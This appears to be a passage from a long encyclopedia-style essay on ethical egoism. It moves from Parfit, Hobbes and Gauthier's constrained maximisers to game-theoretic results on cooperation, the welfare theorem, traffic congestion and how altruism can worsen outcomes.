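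Several critics answered that ordinary morality needs no such revision. Arthur Kuflik argued that it already requires the fishermen to try to agree on a limit, and forbids any of them to let his children free-ride on others' restraint. Adams reports that Parfit later conceded this point. Adams also doubts that bad results show that ordinary morality fails by its own standard. Many people think a doctor should do her best for the patient in front of her, even if this leaves her less able to help other patients later, but they never claimed that following this principle would produce the most of what it values.

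The fishermen are easier to help than the parents because they can talk to one another and see who is cheating, whereas each parent has to decide alone. A parent who gave a stranger's child more than a third of the weight she gave her own would save three strangers' children over one of hers. But Parfit thought that a parent who loved her children might find it impossible to let one of them die for this, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children that much, even if it means the three are not saved.

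Egoists can't borrow ordinary morality's solution. Ordinary morality can require a fisherman to hold back because it includes duties of fairness. A similar amendment to egoism would require Andy to stay silent if he expected Betty to. He would then serve a year in prison instead of going free, and would gain nothing in return, since he would benefit from her silence anyway. Ethical egoism never requires an uncompensated sacrifice. Hammerton suggests another repair for theories that rank outcomes differently for different people, which is to rank the cooperative outcome highest for everyone. An egoist who copied this would have to claim that Andy is better off serving a year in prison than going free at Betty's expense. Someone who counts fairness as part of a person's good might believe that, but it is doubtful that fairness always matters so much to how well a life goes.

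### Why impartial concern is different

Impartial consequentialism holds that everyone should aim at the best outcome, counting everyone's good equally. Parfit argued that it can't be directly self-defeating. If a group's choices together produce the best possible outcome, no member could have made the outcome better by choosing differently, so every member did what consequentialism requires. Egoism lacks this guarantee because it gives Andy and Betty different aims.

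Obeying consequentialism still doesn't guarantee the best result. Suppose both prisoners in Moseley's version of the dilemma want to minimise their combined sentence, and each expects the other to confess. Confessing then makes the total ten years instead of ten and a half, so each is right to confess, although they would have served only four years between them if both had stayed silent. Parfit replies to this kind of case that they would also have followed the theory if both had stayed silent. Consequentialism therefore doesn't direct them away from the best outcome, even though it fails to direct them to it.

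Other philosophers think this is too easy on consequentialism. Temkin (2016), in *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, argues that, depending on the nature of the good, impartial theories may be seriously self-defeating too. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues the same of every interesting theory of what people ought to do. In a stampede, for example, everyone would be safer if everyone stopped, but anyone who stops alone will be trampled without helping anybody, so even people who care about everyone equally may have to keep running. If Budolfson is right, an ethical egoist can say that a fault shared by all theories can't be a reason to reject hers. But impartial people keep running only because they expect others not to stop, while Andy would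 confess even if he were certain that Betty would stay silent.

Parfit also accepted that consequentialism is probably *indirectly* self-defeating. If everyone always tried to do the most good, the results would probably be worse than if people had certain other motives, such as a firm refusal to kill even when they believe killing would make the outcome better. A consequentialist can therefore encourage those motives, much as an egoist can encourage the man in the desert to become trustworthy. But when people acting on such motives produce a worse outcome, the theory sometimes implies that they acted wrongly and that nobody should blame them. Adams thinks that calling an act wrong, when the person is fully responsible for it, implies that blame or remorse is appropriate. He considers separating wrongness from blame a more serious fault in a moral theory than failing to produce the best results.

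## Whether self-interested people can reason their way to moral rules

Andy and Betty would both gain from a rule that kept them silent, so even egoists have a reason to want one. Philosophers since Plato have wondered whether much of morality consists of rules like this, which self-interested people would accept because each gains more from other people's restraint than she loses through her own. It is harder to explain why a self-interested person should keep a rule when breaking it would benefit her more.

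### Gyges and the Foole

In Plato's *Republic*, his brother Glaucon suggests that people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and would least like to be wronged and have no way to hit back. Most people are too weak to manage the first and avoid the second, so they agree to do neither, and they call this justice. To show that nobody keeps the agreement willingly, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon thinks a just man with such a ring would behave no better. In *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, Davis tests whether several defences of rational egoism can meet this challenge.

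Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues that nobody is naturally in Gyges's position, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Without a government, everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else, and the result is a war of each against all. Hobbes's "laws of nature" are rules that a person who wants to survive would work out for escaping this war. The first two require people to seek peace and to give up as much freedom as they want others to give up. The third, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, requires them to keep their covenants, or agreements. Later ones require them to be grateful for gifts, to pardon people who repent, to punish only for the sake of future good, and to take their disputes to an arbitrator. These rules, derived from the desire to stay alive, cover a large part of common-sense morality, and Hobbes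 sums them up as not doing to others what you would not want them to do to you.

Hobbes then imagines an objector, the Foole, who asks whether it is sometimes reasonable to break an agreement, since reason "dictateth to every man his own good", especially when a man would gain enough power to ignore everyone's anger. Hobbes's reply covers cases where the other side has already done its part or a government can enforce the agreement. He says we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, so a gamble that would probably ruin him is foolish even if it happens to succeed. He adds that nobody can survive alone, and that someone who breaks agreements and declares it reasonable can join an alliance, or stay in one, only if his allies misjudge him, which he can't count on.

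Hobbes's reply is a good answer to a Foole who announces his views, but it is harder to answer one who keeps quiet and breaks one carefully chosen agreement in a hundred. Hobbes has to claim that such a person can never reasonably expect to get away with it, which is surely false of some people on some occasions.

### Meeting again

Game theory can make Hobbes's point about allies more exact. Suppose Andy and Betty trade every month, and each can send either good merchandise or rubbish. If both send good merchandise, each gains 9. If only one sends rubbish, the cheater gains 10 and the other gains 0. If both send rubbish, each gains 3. In a single month, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, just as each prisoner did better by confessing.

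But now Betty can threaten to cheat Andy in every later month if he ever cheats her. Cheating would gain him 1 this month (10 instead of 9) and lose him 6 in every later month (3 instead of 9). Let *d* be how much each month matters to him compared with the month before. The later losses are worth 6*d* + 6*d*² + 6*d*³ + … = 6*d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1 when *d* is at least 1/7, so Andy then does at least as well by staying honest. The weight *d* reflects both his impatience and the chance that the trade will continue. If he were perfectly patient, a one-in-seven chance each month of trading again the next month would be enough.

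A milder threat works almost as well. Suppose they agree that after any cheating both will cheat for one month and then return to honest trade. A cheat then loses only 6*d*, so neither gains by cheating when *d* is at least 1/6. This threat is also safer, because a parcel lost in the post would not end the trade for ever.

Repetition makes honesty possible for egoists but doesn't guarantee it. If Betty cheats every month whatever Andy does, his best reply is to cheat too, so permanent cheating is also an equilibrium. The threat of later losses also fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. If *d* is 0.9, Andy's later losses from cheating amount to 54. If cheating in one month would bring him more than 63 instead of the usual 10, he would cheat even if Betty was certain to find out.

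Two self-interested traders face a different problem if they know when their trade will end. If the last month is December, neither has anything to lose by cheating then, so both will. Neither then has a reason to be honest in November, so both will cheat in November too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. But this assumes that each is sure the other will reason in this way. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply repays cooperation with cooperation, self-interested players can cooperate until near the end, because each gains by appearing to be that kind of player.

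Anonymity removes the threat of punishment. If Andy deals with a new stranger every month and none of them knows his record, they can't punish him for it, however much he cares about the future. Gossip, credit records and customer reviews help because they let strangers respond to how he treated other people.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

A trader who stays honest for fear of losing business is doing what is best for her, and she will cheat when cheating becomes the better option. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used game theory to try to show that rational people would keep agreements even when they will never meet again and would gain by cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to ethics, in a 1954 lecture.

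Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a joint plan if she expects others to do theirs, as long as the plan is roughly fair and leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. She behaves like a straightforward maximiser with people she expects to cheat, so she gives up only the extra gain from cheating someone who cooperates. Both kinds try to satisfy whatever preferences they have, so the argument covers egoists but isn't limited to them.

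*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out Gauthier's argument that constrained maximisers can do better than straightforward ones because they cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate. With the earlier payoffs divided by ten, if everyone could read everyone else's character perfectly, a straightforward maximiser would always get 0.3, while a constrained one would get 0.9 whenever she met another of her kind. The argument that a straightforward maximiser must do better assumes that people treat her the same whichever kind of person she is. She would then get 1 instead of 0.9 from people who cooperate, and no less from people who cheat.

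Real people can read one another only imperfectly. Gauthier calls them "translucent" and describes their situation with three numbers:

- *r* is the share of the population that is constrained.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained person who meets a straightforward one will take him for one of her own kind, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

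Everyone can expect at least 0.3 when nobody cooperates or exploits anyone. A constrained person meets another with chance *r*, and with chance *p* they cooperate, which adds 0.6. She meets a straightforward maximiser with chance 1 − *r*, and with chance *q* he exploits her, which costs her the 0.3. So on average she gets

0.3 + 0.6*rp* − 0.3(1 − *r*)*q*

A straightforward maximiser can improve on 0.3 only by exploiting a constrained person, which adds 0.7. On average he gets

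0.3 + 0.7*rq*

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger. Subtracting 0.3 from both and dividing by 0.6*rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 0.7/0.6 + 0.3(1 − *r*)/(0.6*r*)

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for what constrained people lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained people become rarer.

| Share of people who are constrained | Constraint pays if *p*/*q* is more than |
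|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 11/9 (about 1.2) |
| Half | 5/3 (about 1.7) |
| One in four | 8/3 (about 2.7) |
| One in ten | 17/3 (about 5.7) |

Assume that half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.3, constrained people average 0.495 and straightforward ones 0.405. If *q* is 0.5, constrained people average 0.465 and straightforward ones 0.475. If people could only guess at one another's characters, *p* and *q* would be equal and constrained people would never do better. Gauthier therefore thought it irrational to neglect the skill of telling sincere people from insincere ones.

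Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, points out that this does not prove that constraint is always better. Gauthier relied on informal judgments about how readable people are and how many of them are constrained. The formula also takes the number of constrained people as given. If *p* is twice *q*, constraint is better only when more than three-eighths of the population is already constrained. In a society of egoists, the first few to change would lose, even though everyone would gain if everyone changed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's reasoning arguably applies only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

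Even when being constrained benefits someone, it may not be rational for them to act on that constraint. Suppose Betty is constrained, Andy has recognised this, and his good merchandise has already arrived. They will never trade again, and nobody else will hear what she does. Gauthier held that if it was rational for her to become constrained, it is rational for her to send good merchandise in return. But suppose someone offers her a fortune to take a drug that will make her hand her purse to the next stranger she meets. Taking the drug may be sensible, but that doesn't make it sensible to hand over the purse. Parfit similarly said that the man in the desert was rational to become trustworthy but irrational to pay the reward.

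Sugden sees Gauthier's defence as pragmatic. A theory of rational choice should give advice at least as good as what people can manage without it, and constrained people do better than straightforward ones under the right conditions, which is a good reason to become constrained. But ethical egoism applies to individual acts, so it still implies that Betty ought to cheat once the merchandise has arrived.

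### How fair the rules would be

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, points out that being trustworthy is not the same as being just, since someone might faithfully keep an agreement that gives her very little. Gauthier argued that rational people would hold out for fair terms, because someone who accepts any deal better than nothing invites others to demand most of the benefit.

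Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that each person does better to let *others* hold out against the greedy. If enough people refuse to deal with the greedy, fewer people will find greed worthwhile. Someone who still deals with those who remain greedy benefits from the drop in greed and gets the extra business as well. Koons shows that this can be another prisoner's dilemma. In his figures, two people get 2 each if both hold out and 1 each if both give in. If only one gives in, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0.

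His solution is for people who hold out to refuse to deal with those who give in, with anyone who deals with them, and so on without end. If nearly everyone did this, nobody would gain by giving in. But Koons notes that people could apply this policy to any of infinitely many conceptions of fairness. Self-interest might therefore lead people to enforce some standard without giving them a way to identify which one is just.

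### Feelings and rules

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), used emotions to explain how people can commit themselves to acts against their material interest. In one example, a thief is tempted by a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court to get it back. If the owner cares only about money, the thief can safely take the briefcase. But if the thief knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he will leave it alone. The owner therefore benefits from being someone who would go to court even at a loss.

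Guilt can support honesty in a similar way. If guilt took 2 off Betty's payoff whenever she cheated an honest partner, cheating would bring her 8 and honesty 9. An egoist can accept this more easily than Gauthier's argument, because honesty is best for Betty once she counts the guilt. Guilt would also affect someone with Gyges's ring, since it doesn't depend on other people finding out. But guilt only brings Betty honest partners if they can tell that she would feel it. Frank thought they often could, because blushing and tone of voice are hard to control. He didn't expect cheats to disappear, because when nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check, and cheats prosper until they become common enough for people to start checking again.

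Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, calculate when the fear of being found out makes it in a person's interest to cooperate in a single encounter. Suppose a woman can give up *c* to give another person *b*. She thinks he will cooperate with probability β, but that if she decides to cheat, he will notice with probability α and cheat too. She then expects βb − *c* from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from cheating, so cooperating is at least as good for her if αβb is at least *c*. For example, if she can give up 1 to give him 5, and thinks he is as likely to cooperate as not, she should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a two-in-five chance that he would notice her decision to cheat. The result depends on her beliefs, so it may explain why people cooperate with strangers over a computer, where nobody can see them. But an egoist who realised that nobody could detect her intentions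 would have no reason to go on cooperating.

Gregory Kavka, who proposed predominant egoism, coined the term "reconciliation project" for the attempt to show that morality and self-interest agree. In a 1984 essay he asked whether a moral way of life is generally prudent, given the punishments that societies impose and the guilt that most people feel. The claim that it is prudent is easier to defend than the claim that every right act benefits the person who does it, because people who judge case by case often misjudge which offences they can get away with, and the penalty for a mistake can be much larger than the gain.

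Suppose that in the monthly trade Andy can sometimes hide his cheating, and that *d* is 0.9. Cheating gains him 1, but he loses trade worth 54 if Betty finds out, so he needs to be more than 98% sure that she won't for cheating to be worth the risk. If he thinks the risk is 1% and it is really 5%, he loses 1.7 on average each time he cheats. Someone who knows that he makes such mistakes may do better by ruling out cheating altogether. Unlike Hobbes, Kavka can admit that some offences benefit the offender, as long as people can't reliably identify them in advance. But someone who could identify one would have no self-interested reason to follow the rule in that case.

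### The powerless, the secret and the dead

In Hobbes's version, everyone matters because even the weakest can kill the strongest. Infants, animals and many severely disabled people lack that power, as does one person facing an organised group. Gauthier's constrained maximisers could cooperate perfectly with one another while keeping slaves who had no power to resist. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and some people with severe disabilities.

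One reply is that powerful people often care about powerless ones. Parents, for example, won't accept rules that let others harm their children. Another is that almost anyone could become disabled, so self-interested people would agree to protect disabled people as a kind of insurance. These replies work in many cases, but neither covers someone born with a severe disability whom nobody powerful cares about.

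Self-interested people would agree to a rule requiring easy rescues, such as pulling a stranger out of a canal, because anybody might fall in and the rescuer only gets a wet sleeve. A constrained maximiser would have a reason to rescue the stranger if she thought he would do the same for her. She would have no such reason to rescue a drowning infant with no family.

The pension treasurer, who can take the money and escape to an island, is a modern Gyges. He doesn't need future trade, and he may have checked his escape route so carefully that Kavka's warning about mistakes doesn't apply. Gauthier could answer that people judge character as well as deeds, so the treasurer had to seem honest when the fund hired him. If he had always planned to steal the money, he might have given himself away. But perhaps he is honest except when he can safely steal a fortune, and didn't know this about himself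 until the chance came. His employers would then have had little to notice.

The soldier who throws himself on a grenade is an even harder case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, future cooperation can't make up for the loss of his life. An agreement made beforehand might still be in his interest. Suppose a grenade may land among five soldiers, each equally likely to be nearest to it. The nearest could smother it and die, or dive into a trench and leave the other four to die. If all five would dive, each has a four-in-five chance of dying, but if all five would smother it, the chance is only one in five. Each soldier therefore gains by belonging to a group whose members would all smother it. But once the grenade lands, the nearest soldier gains nothing by keeping the agreement, so a disposition he adopted out of self-interest will save the others only if he no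 longer considers what he will gain.

### Whether a convert is still an egoist

Some egoists might say that people get the full benefits of cooperation only if they really care about others, rather than just acting as if they do. An egoist would then have a self-interested reason to convert to another morality. Shaver doubts this, because other people often can't see someone's motives and may not care about them. Conversion is also risky, since a convert can't refuse a sacrifice just because it isn't in their interest. He thinks it is safer to remain an egoist and cooperate in most cases. If Gauthier is right that people's motives are fairly easy to see, pretending is riskier than Shaver suggests, but a good actor may still do better than a convert.

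Even if conversion serves a person's interests, whether she is still an egoist depends on what she now believes. If she thinks she ought to keep a promise because she made it, she has given up ethical egoism, whatever led her to do so, just as a woman who married for money and came to love her husband no longer stays with him for the money. If she has instead trained herself to keep promises while still believing that only self-interest makes acts right, she is still an egoist, but she has to regard some of her own promise-keeping as wrong. Rule egoism would avoid both results, but its defenders have to explain, as in the case of the pension treasurer, why someone should follow a rule when she can see that breaking it would serve her better.

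Narveson (1996), in *Ethical Egoism*, argues that rational egoists should abandon egoism as a moral theory. Moral rules are for groups, and self-interested people will accept only rules that benefit each of them if everyone complies. A rule that lets people lie, steal and kill whenever it serves their interests would fail this test, so rational egoists would reject it.

On this account, it is wrong to cheat Andy because he would not accept rules that allowed it, and other people need his cooperation. This gives Andy grounds for complaint, which ethical egoism does not. But Prichard and Ewing would still object that harming him would be wrong even if nobody needed anything from him.

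## When self-interest benefits everyone and when concern for others does harm

Moral rules usually make people better off by restraining self-interest. But traders who care only about profit often benefit people they have never met, and kind people sometimes make things worse. An ethical egoist can use these cases to answer the charge that self-interest leads to worse outcomes, but not to show that self-interest makes acts right.

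### Private vices and the invisible hand

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor who settled in London, published a poem in 1705 about a thriving beehive full of cheats and vain spenders. The bees grumble about dishonesty until Jove makes them all honest. Lawyers, jailers and locksmiths then lose their work, nobody buys luxuries, and the few remaining bees fly off to live in a hollow tree. Mandeville reprinted the poem in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), subtitled *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. He thought vice was useful only when the law kept it in check and a skilful politician turned it to public benefit.

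Part of Mandeville's fable rests on a mistake, because the locksmiths in a hive without thieves could make something else. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith instead accused Mandeville of counting almost every self-regarding desire as a vice, even the wish for ordinary comforts.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith describes a merchant who invests at home because he can keep an eye on his money there, and in whatever will produce the most valuable goods because that brings the most profit. In doing so, he unintentionally adds as much as he can to the country's output. Smith claimed only that such a man "frequently" serves society better than he would by trying to. He thought people in the same trade rarely meet without plotting to raise prices. He also wanted governments to pay for courts, defence and public works that no individual would find profitable, and he supported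 a legal limit on interest rates.

### What the first welfare theorem proves

In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved a precise version of Smith's claim, the first welfare theorem. It concerns a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys and sells whatever suits her best at the going prices and no good runs short. The theorem says that such an outcome is *efficient*, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. It requires that:

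- nobody is big enough to influence prices;
- everything people care about has a price, so that nobody's choices harm or help others except through the market;
- buyers and sellers know what they are trading;
- everyone would always like a little more of something.

The proof is short if we ignore production. Suppose that sharing out the same goods differently would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. Anna's new share must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as they have, or they could have bought it and had money left for something they wanted. So the new shares together must cost more than everything people own, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods at the same prices.

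Each of the conditions under which self-interest benefits everyone fails in some markets. A monopolist can raise prices, a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke but cannot charge for it, and a used-car dealer knows more about his cars than his customers do.

Even when all the conditions hold, an efficient outcome can be terrible. If one person owns all the bread and giving any away would make her worse off, letting everyone else starve is efficient. Someone who is too ill to work and owns nothing has nothing to trade for food. Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that rural labourers starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 because their wages bought far less rice than before, although food was not exceptionally scarce. Other scholars dispute his figures. A companion theorem shows that, under further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing property and then letting people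 trade. But those who would lose property have no self-interested reason to agree.

The theorem also assumes that people don't care what others consume. If two rich neighbours both want a beggar to eat, each may free-ride by leaving the other to feed him. All three could then be better off if both neighbours gave a little more. The beggar is still better off than if neither neighbour cared.

### Traders who bid at random

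In the 1950s the economist Vernon Smith began testing markets in the classroom. He gave each buyer a private value for an imaginary good and each seller a private cost, and let them call out offers. A buyer's profit was her value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus his cost. Although nobody knew anyone else's figures, prices usually settled within a few rounds near the level that economic theory predicts, and traders made nearly all the possible gains.

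In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders in experimental markets with computer programs that made random offers. When the market rules stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the programs made nearly 99% of the possible gains, about as much as human traders in the same markets. Without that restriction they did much worse.

The restriction guarantees that every trade adds to the total. If a buyer values a good at 10 and a seller can supply it for 4, trading at any price between the two gives them a joint gain of 6. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs are also more likely to make acceptable offers, so the missed trades are mostly those that would have produced small gains.

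These experiments are therefore better evidence about rules than about motives. Random bidders do about as well as self-interested ones. The experimenters also ruled out fraud, theft and harm to third parties, and gave every trader something to trade.

### Two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which self-interest fails. In the modern version, two roads lead to the same town. One always takes an hour. The other takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it. Since the second road never takes more than an hour, selfish drivers all choose it, and everyone spends an hour on the road.

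If a fraction *x* of the drivers took the congested road, the average journey would be *x*² + (1 − *x*) hours. The average is lowest, at three-quarters of an hour, when half the drivers take that road. Those drivers would arrive in 30 minutes and the rest in an hour, so some would gain and nobody would lose.

For traffic, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of it. When each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic, the ratio can reach 5/2, according to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013).

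Concern for others helps on Pigou's roads. A driver on the congested road spends *x* hours there and adds *x* hours in total to other drivers' journeys. If she gives their time a weight of *a* relative to her own, she takes that road only while *x* + *ax* is less than an hour.

| Weight on other people's time | Share using the congested road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
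| 1/4 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| 1/2 | 67% | 47 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |

Selfish drivers would reach the same 45 minutes if they had to pay a toll they disliked as much as a half-hour delay. The toll puts a price on road space, which the welfare theorem requires and Pigou's roads otherwise lack. So either better rules or better motives can solve this problem.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Trying to help people can change how they behave. The economist James Buchanan made this point in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, sets out the outcomes as follows, where 4 is best, 1 is worst and the Samaritan's ranking comes first:

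| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this and works less, so she gets her second-best outcome. If she could convince him that she would help only if he worked, he would work, since he prefers working and getting help to doing neither. But if he stopped working anyway, she would still prefer to help, so he needn't believe her.

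In this table the recipient gets exactly what he wants, so it is odd to say that helping harms him. According to the economics publication ProMarket, Buchanan's Samaritan gives in order to change the recipient's behaviour, and his gains bring her no satisfaction in themselves. Someone who cared about him for his own sake might not mind this outcome. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly concludes that when the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the outcome is efficient and suits both players. The example shows harm to the recipient only if we add that dependence is bad for him in the long run. Economists often add this, though ProMarket acknowledges that the evidence isn't always clear.

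If dependence harms the recipient, kindness can make the problem harder to solve. Buchanan thought modern people were too "soft" to bear the short-term pain of refusing help. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, which adds altruism to the model, finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to refuse. Buchanan proposed that the Samaritan hand the decision to an agent bound by rules set in advance. A Samaritan who cares about the recipient has a reason to accept this arrangement, because it keeps her reluctance to refuse from harming him.

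Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when aid replaces work. He imagines a poor farmer who works four hours a day and still goes hungry. If a donor gives the household just enough food to cover the shortage, the farmer keeps working four hours. If the household gets more than that, he may cut back to two. A small tractor and training might lead him to work eight if he has spare land. In Philippine household data, Sescon found that gifts and money from relatives generally went with less work, but with more work among people who already worked long hours.

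### Too soft to punish

Altruists may also be reluctant to punish free riders. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model a group whose members contribute effort to a shared project. Each member has some concern for the others, regardless of how those others behave, and some desire to hurt those who contribute too little. Concern makes members contribute more but punish less, so a member can contribute less without being punished.

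In one case of the model, each unit of effort a member contributes brings every member a benefit of 0.2, and the desire to punish has a strength of 0.1. If members give the others' average payoff a weight of 0.02, they contribute about 40% of what they could. At a weight of 0.06 they contribute only 20%, because 20% is then enough to avoid punishment. Contributions rise again at higher weights, but so slowly that they never get back to 40%, even if members value the others' average payoff almost as much as their own.

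Some evidence supports the model's main assumption. In one experiment, American students who were more altruistic spent less on punishing low contributors, although the effect was small. Russian adults who contributed more also punished less. But Hwang and Bowles concede that altruism might also make people angrier at free riders because they care about the victims, which could cancel the effect.

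*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) suggests that when players can see one another's strategies in advance, unconditional givers provide income for people who only take, whereas people who cooperate only with cooperators make selfishness unprofitable. Someone who wants the group to do well may therefore do more good by refusing to help some of its members.

### Altruists in traffic

Concern for others can also leave people in a bad situation that selfish people would escape. Suppose Anna lives next to the north bridge and Ben next to the south bridge. Crossing either bridge takes 10 minutes if one car uses it, or 20 minutes each if two do. Because of old roadworks, each is used to driving 15 minutes to the far bridge, so each journey takes 25 minutes.

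Suppose Anna and Ben each cross the bridge by the other's house, and each journey takes 25 minutes. If Anna alone switches to the bridge by her own house, she will share it with Ben, and her journey will fall to 20 minutes while his rises to 35. A selfish Anna would switch. Ben would then move to the empty bridge by his house, and both journeys would take 10 minutes. If Anna cared equally about them both, she would not switch, because switching would save her 5 minutes but add 10 to Ben's journey. If Ben reasoned in the same way, both would go on driving 25 minutes.

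This assumes that each of them treats the other's choice as fixed. A phone call would solve the problem, so they lack coordination rather than better motives. But large groups of drivers can't phone one another, and in networks like this, total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be three times the best possible among people who care equally about everyone, compared with 2.5 times among selfish people. If the detour took 20 minutes, Anna and Ben could be stuck at exactly three times the best total.

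These are worst cases, and in simpler networks altruism reliably helps. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers drivers who each choose one road from the same set, where delays rise linearly with traffic. The worst ratio is 4/3 if all drivers are selfish, at most 6/5 if half care equally about everyone, and 1 if all do. When there are very many drivers, each adding a negligible amount of traffic, and all are equally altruistic, the worst ratio also falls as their altruism rises.

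Mixtures of selfish and altruistic drivers are less predictable. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that even a few altruists improve traffic if every driver can use every route and the network belongs to a simple class in which Braess's paradox can't occur. In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose two routes each have one road that always takes an hour and another whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and each takes 90 minutes. If an instant shortcut opens between the two congestible roads, every selfish driver uses both, and the journey takes two hours. On networks where the paradox can occur, altruists can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish.

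### Loyalty to one's own group

Many people care much more about their family, party or country than about outsiders. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) compares this with selfishness and with equal concern for everyone.

Here is a version of one of their examples. Two sisters, and two brothers from another family, must each join one of two clubs. Each sister is friends with a different brother. Siblings who join the same club each gain 1, and friends who join the same club each gain 2. If the sisters join one club and the brothers the other, each person gets 1, for a total of 4. If all four join the same club, each gets 3, for a total of 12.

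If the families start in separate clubs, a selfish sister would move, because she would gain 2 and lose 1. A sister who cared equally about all four would also move, because her friend would gain 2 too and her sister would lose only 1. But a sister who cared equally about herself and her sister, and not about the brothers, would have no reason to move, because the sisters' combined gain of 2 would equal their combined loss. If the brothers think the same way, the families stay apart.

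For each type of situation, Han and colleagues calculate how many times worse the worst equilibrium can be than the best outcome:

| Situation | Selfish people | Equal concern for everyone | Concern only for one's own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two clubs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dividing effort among friendships, when both sides' efforts simply add up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Driving, when each driver matters and delays rise in a straight line | 5/2 | 3 | 4 |

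These analyses generally assume that group members can't plan together, which fits a nation better than a family. The ratios also describe the worst possible outcome, not the usual one. Even so, the result weakens any simple contrast between self-interest and concern for others. Concern limited to one's own group can lead to worse outcomes than either no concern for others or equal concern for all, even when the group ignores outsiders without being hostile to them.

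### Rules for people who serve only one another

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask whether altruists would be easier to govern. They study Berge equilibrium, in which each player's partners are doing the best they can for her, given what she does. In this equilibrium, the prisoners Andy and Betty would both stay silent, since each would choose whatever was best for the other.

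A planner designing a voting procedure doesn't know people's preferences, so she needs a procedure that leads to the outcomes she is aiming for, and no others, whatever those preferences are. Savva and colleagues prove that if people may rank the options in any order, without ties, and behave in Berge's way, the only efficient goal such a procedure can achieve is to give one particular person her favourite option every time. Here "efficient" means only that the procedure never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. With three or more self-interested people, the planner has better choices, such as letting one person name another who then decides. She can achieve every goal with self-interested people that she can achieve with Berge's altruists, but not the reverse. Savva and colleagues call this the "altruism tax" and compare it to Smith's remark about the merchant.

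The difficulty shows up in a committee choosing between a library, a park and a pool:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Library | Pool | Park |
| Second member | Library | Park | Pool |
| Third member | Park | Pool | Library |

The planner wants the favourite of either ordinary member to be a possible result, so both the park and the library must be equilibria. The park is the chair's worst option. If the others are doing their best for her and the result is still the park, her vote must rule out every other result. By the same reasoning, when the result is the library, the third member's vote must rule out everything but the library. But the chair can cast the vote that forces the park while the third member casts the vote that forces the library. The result would then have to be both a park and a library, so no procedure can do what the planner wants.

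This result concerns an extreme altruist, who gives her own preferences no weight when choosing how to act. Most people who care about others also care about themselves, and Savva and colleagues report mostly favourable results for that kind of altruism in earlier work, such as that it tends to bring spending on shared goods closer to the efficient level. Their theorem also doesn't apply when preferences are more limited, as in a matching market where everyone would rather have any partner than none. But the theorem shows that people who devote themselves to one another's wishes can be harder to govern well, partly because the planner can no longer tell whose vote is out of line.

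### Not knowing how much others care

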